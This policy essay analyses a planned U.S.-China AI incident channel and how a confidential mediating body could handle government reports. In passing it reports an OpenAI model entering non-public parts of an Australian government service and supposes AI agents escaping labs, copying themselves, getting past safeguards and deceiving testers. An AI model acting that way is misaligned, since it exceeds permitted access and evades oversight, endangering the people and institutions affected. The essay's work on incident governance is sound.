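Governments might now need to explain incidents at AI developers to one another. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to a company disclosure reported in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The IAEA collects confidential reports of missing nuclear material from governments, but no international body does the same for AI incidents. The United States and China, which lead in the most advanced AI, have instead agreed to warn each other directly.

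### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen that subject.

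Five days later, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. China's State Council published almost the same sentence the next day, but with "AI" in place of "SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

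Under a separate plan, the armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent still described the AI channel as something the two countries planned to build. He said it would let either government quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models, in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He added that cooperation would not mean the two countries' interests always aligned. A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

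Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Ng (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their next meeting should be at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

In the theory's terms, the planned channel is direct talk, with no third party and no noise. The published statements do not commit either side to a particular response. The channel could become long talk if officials use it to question each other before they act, and that alone might bring some of the benefit of a mediator.

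### Where other AI incident reports go

Most existing arrangements deal with companies or with public information:

- The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.
- The OECD has published a common framework for describing AI incidents, but its own incident monitor relies on news coverage.
- The international network of national AI institutes works mainly on testing methods, and China was not a founding member.
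- The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. Both include Chinese and American participants or invite them, but neither has the job of receiving confidential incident reports.

No body is publicly known to take confidential AI incident reports from both the United States and China.

The proposals closest to such a body would also have the U.S. and Chinese governments talk directly. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel limited to technical information about incidents, with regular exchanges in quiet times to keep it working. It favours two members over many because a small group is easier to coordinate and has fewer competing political agendas. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggest a standing dialogue modelled on the two militaries' talks about safety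 at sea. They argue that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Lawfare published an earlier proposal for a hotline that would cover both civilian and military AI.

An international body with many members also faces political resistance. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). But Trump opposed global regulation of AI in Shenzhen, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. A mediator would not need many members or any regulatory power, since its messages bind no one. A small office in a third country could take private reports from Washington and Beijing and send each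 graded advice under a published rule. Whether that would improve on the direct channel depends on several conditions, only some of which AI incidents meet.

### How far apart the two governments are

A mediator helps most when the conflict of interest is moderate. How much Washington's and Beijing's interests conflict probably varies a great deal with the type of incident.

If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and started copying itself onto computers in the United States and a rival country, each government would want the other to shut down the copies quickly, so a direct message would probably be enough. Their interests conflict much more if a laboratory discovers a dangerous ability in its most advanced model. A full report would tell the rival how far the laboratory had got and perhaps which line of research to follow. If the state with the best system also loses the most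 when its rival speeds up, Dai and Merotto's result suggests that no confidential body could get a useful report from that state.

A mediator has the best chance with incidents between these extremes, which embarrass a government without revealing much about its lead. Examples might be a stolen model, an agent that got past a safeguard, or a near miss in a power grid. The reporting government would want its rival to take precautions, but would not want the rival to cut off its companies or exploit the weakness.

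The body would also have to know which way members were likely to mislead it, and the evidence is mixed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that Trump dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while the Chinese leadership and Chinese-backed media called similar warnings by Anthropic's chief executive "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Each side therefore suspected people of exaggerating the danger to slow its progress.

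But governments also have reason to conceal information. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued in July that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that would have good reason to say less at the talks.

Governments probably exaggerate when they warn about AI in general and conceal information when they report on their own laboratories. A designer could separate these two subjects.

 
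The body would therefore need false alarms for reports on members' own laboratories and false reassurances for general warnings.

### What the receiver can do after an alert

A mediator cannot improve on long direct talks when the receiver has only two options. Deciding whether an intrusion was an attack, and whether to retaliate, is close to such a choice. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warns that Washington and Beijing share no criteria for when an incident warrants notice and no understanding of how to respond. A technical fault could then look like an attack. To tell the two apart, the governments need a line on which they can question each other, and a mediator would help little.

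Defensive measures give an incident body more options to recommend. After a warning about a misbehaving agent, a government could ask companies to check their logs, tell them to patch certain software, disconnect the most exposed systems or suspend similar models altogether. An incident body could publish these as numbered steps and recommend one of them in each alert. Members would be free to do something else, but they would at least know what the alert meant.

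### Keeping secrets from the members and the host

An AI incident report could remain sensitive for years, so the body's annual risk of a leak would have to be very low.

Officials on loan from a member government might report back to that government, so an AI incident body would do better to hire its own staff and let very few of them see the reports. The host country could tap the body's lines or pressure local employees. The files would also attract codebreakers, and the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make it harder to promise that a stolen encrypted file will stay unreadable.

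The body could delete each report as soon as it had sent its advice, which would limit what a thief could steal. But then nobody could check whether it had followed its rule. It could instead split every report among several institutions independent of both governments, so that none of them could read it alone.

### When the rival can find out anyway

A leak from the mediator reveals what the sender reported, so it mainly hurts senders who told the truth and discourages honesty. If the rival instead discovers a failure independently, the sender is hurt whether or not it told the truth.

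Suppose that in the hazard-and-failure game the receiver has a 50 percent chance of discovering any failure on its own. A sender whose failure is discovered gets 10 whatever it reported, so the risk of discovery gives it no reason to lie. A receiver that has looked for a failure and found none has less reason to suspect one when it gets a "*t*" message. The mediator can therefore pass on up to 85 percent of genuine hazard reports, compared with 70 percent before, without tempting the receiver to exploit the sender after a "*t*" message. As discovery approaches certainty, however, the receiver learns almost everything without the mediator.

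Incidents that reach other people's computers often leave traces there, as the intrusion into the Australian service could have. A model that deceives its testers inside a laboratory may leave no traces that a foreign government can see. A confidential body would be most useful for these internal incidents, but they are also the easiest for a government to hide.

### A published rule for members that conceal

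Suppose that two states each send the body one return a month, giving the severity of their worst AI incident on a scale from 0 to 1. Each wants the other's response to be 1/4 lower than the other would choose if it knew the truth. The best mediation rule is the one given earlier for a bias of 1/4, with the scale flipped:

- After a report above 5/6, the body always issues a serious alert, which recommends a response of 3/4.
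- After any other report, it recommends a response of 5/12 nine times in ten. The tenth time, on average, it issues a serious alert anyway.

If every severity is equally likely, two-thirds of serious alerts are genuine. The average severity is 11/12 for genuine alerts and 5/12 for false ones. As with the original rule, states do best by reporting honestly, and the receiver does best by following the recommendation.

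The two states file 24 returns a year. Under the model's assumptions, 4 of these report a grave incident and 20 do not, and the body turns 2 of the 20 into serious alerts. Members would therefore receive 6 serious alerts a year, 2 of them false. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how often states would have grave AI incidents to report.

States would have to file the monthly return even when nothing has happened. Otherwise, a state that wants the mildest possible response would skip its return to avoid the risk of a false alarm. Members would have to treat a missing return as if it reported a grave incident.

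If grave incidents are rarer, the body must also send fewer false alerts. The table compares two policies for 24 returns a year. The first keeps the one-in-ten rule, and the second keeps the ratio at one false alert for every two genuine ones.

| Grave incidents a year | False alarms under the one-in-ten rule | Share of serious alerts that are false | False alarms if one alert in three is false |
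|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 33% | 2 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 52% | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 70% | 0.5 |

If there is one grave incident a year, the one-in-ten rule makes most alerts false. The receiver's best response to an alert would then fall from 3/4 to about 0.57, assuming the average severities stayed the same. One false alarm every two years would keep the original proportion of false alerts, although the best proportion would depend on how severe the typical incident was.

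The body therefore needs a fairly good idea of how often grave incidents occur, even before it has received any honest reports. It would also have to revise the rule as AI systems changed. If grave incidents became more common and the number of false alarms stayed the same, members would take each alert more seriously, and states would again have a reason to conceal incidents.

### False alarms in an emergency

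Two false alarms a year are much more dangerous if armed forces react to them than if each leads only to software checks. In the spring of 2026 the United States came close to intercepting a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly suggested that it was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, according to unnamed sources cited in TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). The mistake came from a chatbot, not a mediator, but it shows how far a military response can go before anyone checks the information behind it.

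Even a small risk per alarm adds up. If each false alarm had a 1 percent chance of setting off a military confrontation, two a year would mean an 18 percent chance of at least one confrontation in ten years. With one false alarm every other year, the chance would be about 5 percent. The 1 percent is only an assumption, and a government would want to know the real figure before agreeing to any deliberate false alarms.

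The noise would be even more harmful with senders that exaggerate, because the body would sometimes have to send the receiver a reassurance after a report of a grave incident. If an AI agent were spreading through hospital networks at the time, the receiver might lose the hours in which it could have stopped the agent. Under the rule for concealing senders, every grave report at least leads to a serious alert.

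The body's director would find either rule hard to follow. If two navies were facing each other in the Taiwan Strait when the random draw called for a false alarm about a Chinese model, most people would think it right for the director to suppress the alarm. But if members expect the director to suppress false alarms in tense weeks, they will treat any alert in such a week as certainly genuine. They will respond more strongly, and a state with a real incident will have more reason to hide it.

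The body could write this exception into its rule and announce that it sends no false alarms while either side's forces are on heightened alert. Everyone would then know how to read its messages. But the body would no longer encourage honesty during a crisis, and using it would be much like talking directly, with an extra step.

The direct channel could also defeat the noise by revealing which alerts are false. After a serious alert about China, American officials would call Beijing and ask whether it was real. They would learn little from a denial, because China would also deny a real incident. But if a state with no incident could easily prove that nothing had happened, it would do so after every false alarm. Officials could then infer that any alert without such proof was genuine, and the noise would no longer protect those who report honestly. The scheme therefore works only as long as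 states find it hard to prove their innocence, which is an awkward requirement for an arrangement meant to prevent misunderstandings.

### What a body could offer that a hotline cannot

Besides noise, another argument for a confidential body is that it could include more countries than a channel between Washington and Beijing. Such a channel does not help third countries, even though incidents can affect them, as when OpenAI's model entered a service in June that belonged to Australia. A body with more members could warn the countries at risk without revealing where the information came from.

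An AI incident body could also take reports from laboratories. Stanciuc noted that, before the September talks, the American side reportedly intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. A company may fear its own regulator more than a foreign government, and reporting to a body outside both countries could give it some distance from both governments. The experience of American pilots suggests that immunity would help more, but each government would have to grant it to its own companies.

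The body could also give governments information in return for their reports, as in Dai and Merotto's model. A government that admits one of its AI agents escaped might learn how others contained similar agents. An ordinary hotline cannot make information conditional on reporting, because one side can listen to the other's warnings without sending any of its own.

An AI incident body could publish totals and trends without naming anyone. Governments might learn, for example, that AI agents were getting past a common safeguard more often than a year before, and ask their laboratories to test the safeguard.

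### Anonymity among very few senders

These protections are weak when only a few countries build the most advanced systems. If the body has only two members, reports cannot be anonymous, because each member knows that any report it did not write came from the other. Publishing only totals does not help either, because each member can subtract its own reports.

Adding members provides limited anonymity if two countries still account for most incidents. Suppose American developers have 45 percent of all reportable incidents, Chinese developers 35 percent and everyone else 20 percent. An American official who knows that an anonymous report is not American will put the chance that it is Chinese at 64 percent. Technical details, such as the kind of chip or the language of the prompts, could raise it further. There are more laboratories than countries to suspect, but a rival government may care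 only about which country a laboratory is in.

Public distrust is another obstacle. The US Census Bureau faced lawsuits and anger from demographers when it added noise to population counts, even though those counts required no emergency response. A minister who shut down a hospital's computers after a random alert would have trouble explaining it to parliament. The body could reduce the problem by calling its messages advice and presenting the extra ones as unannounced drills, which people already accept from fire brigades. The wording would need testing, since mediation in the Hong Kong experiments helped only when the language of the messages fitted the rule.

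Distrust between the governments might stop the project earlier. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, expects that distrust could hinder even the direct channel. He suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, EconoTimes reported.

### Evidence that the receiver can check

Chan's suggestion points to a simpler alternative to noise, which is to give the receiver evidence it can check. A government that warns of a flaw in widely used software can describe the flaw, and the receiver can test it on its own machines. A warning about an escaped agent can include a sample of the agent's code or the addresses of computers the agent has used. The receiver then does not need to trust the sender's motives to believe that the problem exists. Corrao and Dai's comparison also favours verification over mediation, at least for senders whose preferences do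 not depend on the facts.

The logs that prove a model deceived its testers may also show how the laboratory trained it. When evidence is sensitive in this way, an incident body could act as an inspector. Its engineers would examine the logs in confidence and pass on only a severity grade, much as the IAEA can examine intelligence without showing it to all its members. The grade would be true, so the body would not need to issue false alarms, and members could rely on the grade more than on a state's own word.

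Using an AI incident body as a mediator would require more of the two governments than adding noise would, because foreign engineers would see material from their leading laboratories. Both might refuse. Even if they agreed, they might send only the incidents they were happy to have examined, and the body would learn little about the rest.

### Urgent warnings and routine reports

An urgent warning becomes less useful with every hour of delay. Before 1963 Soviet diplomats in Washington sent messages home by telegraph runner, and the Cuban missile crisis persuaded both governments to set up a hotline, as Lawfare recounts. An AI agent can do a lot of damage in the time a secretariat would need to receive a report, apply its rule and draft an alert. For incidents still in progress, a direct warning with as much checkable evidence as the sender can share and no deliberate errors is therefore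 better. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends regular exchanges in quiet times, which would let the officials on each end get to know each other.

Routine reports are better suited to a mediator. If a body publishes annual figures on past incidents, a delay of a few weeks does no harm. Governments can respond in small steps, such as spending somewhat more on monitoring or tightening a testing standard, and are unlikely to take military action because an annual figure rose by one.

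The receiver can also correct for noise in such figures. Suppose a state files 12 monthly returns, two of which report a grave incident, and the body gives each of the other ten a one-in-ten chance of being counted as grave. The published figure will be 3 on average. A receiver who knows the rule can subtract a tenth of the returns, 1.2, and divide the result by 0.9, which gives 2. In any one year this estimate is typically off by about one incident, a large error for so small a number. Averaged over five years, the typical error falls to about half an incident a year, which is small enough to detect a doubling of grave incidents but not a rise of a fifth.
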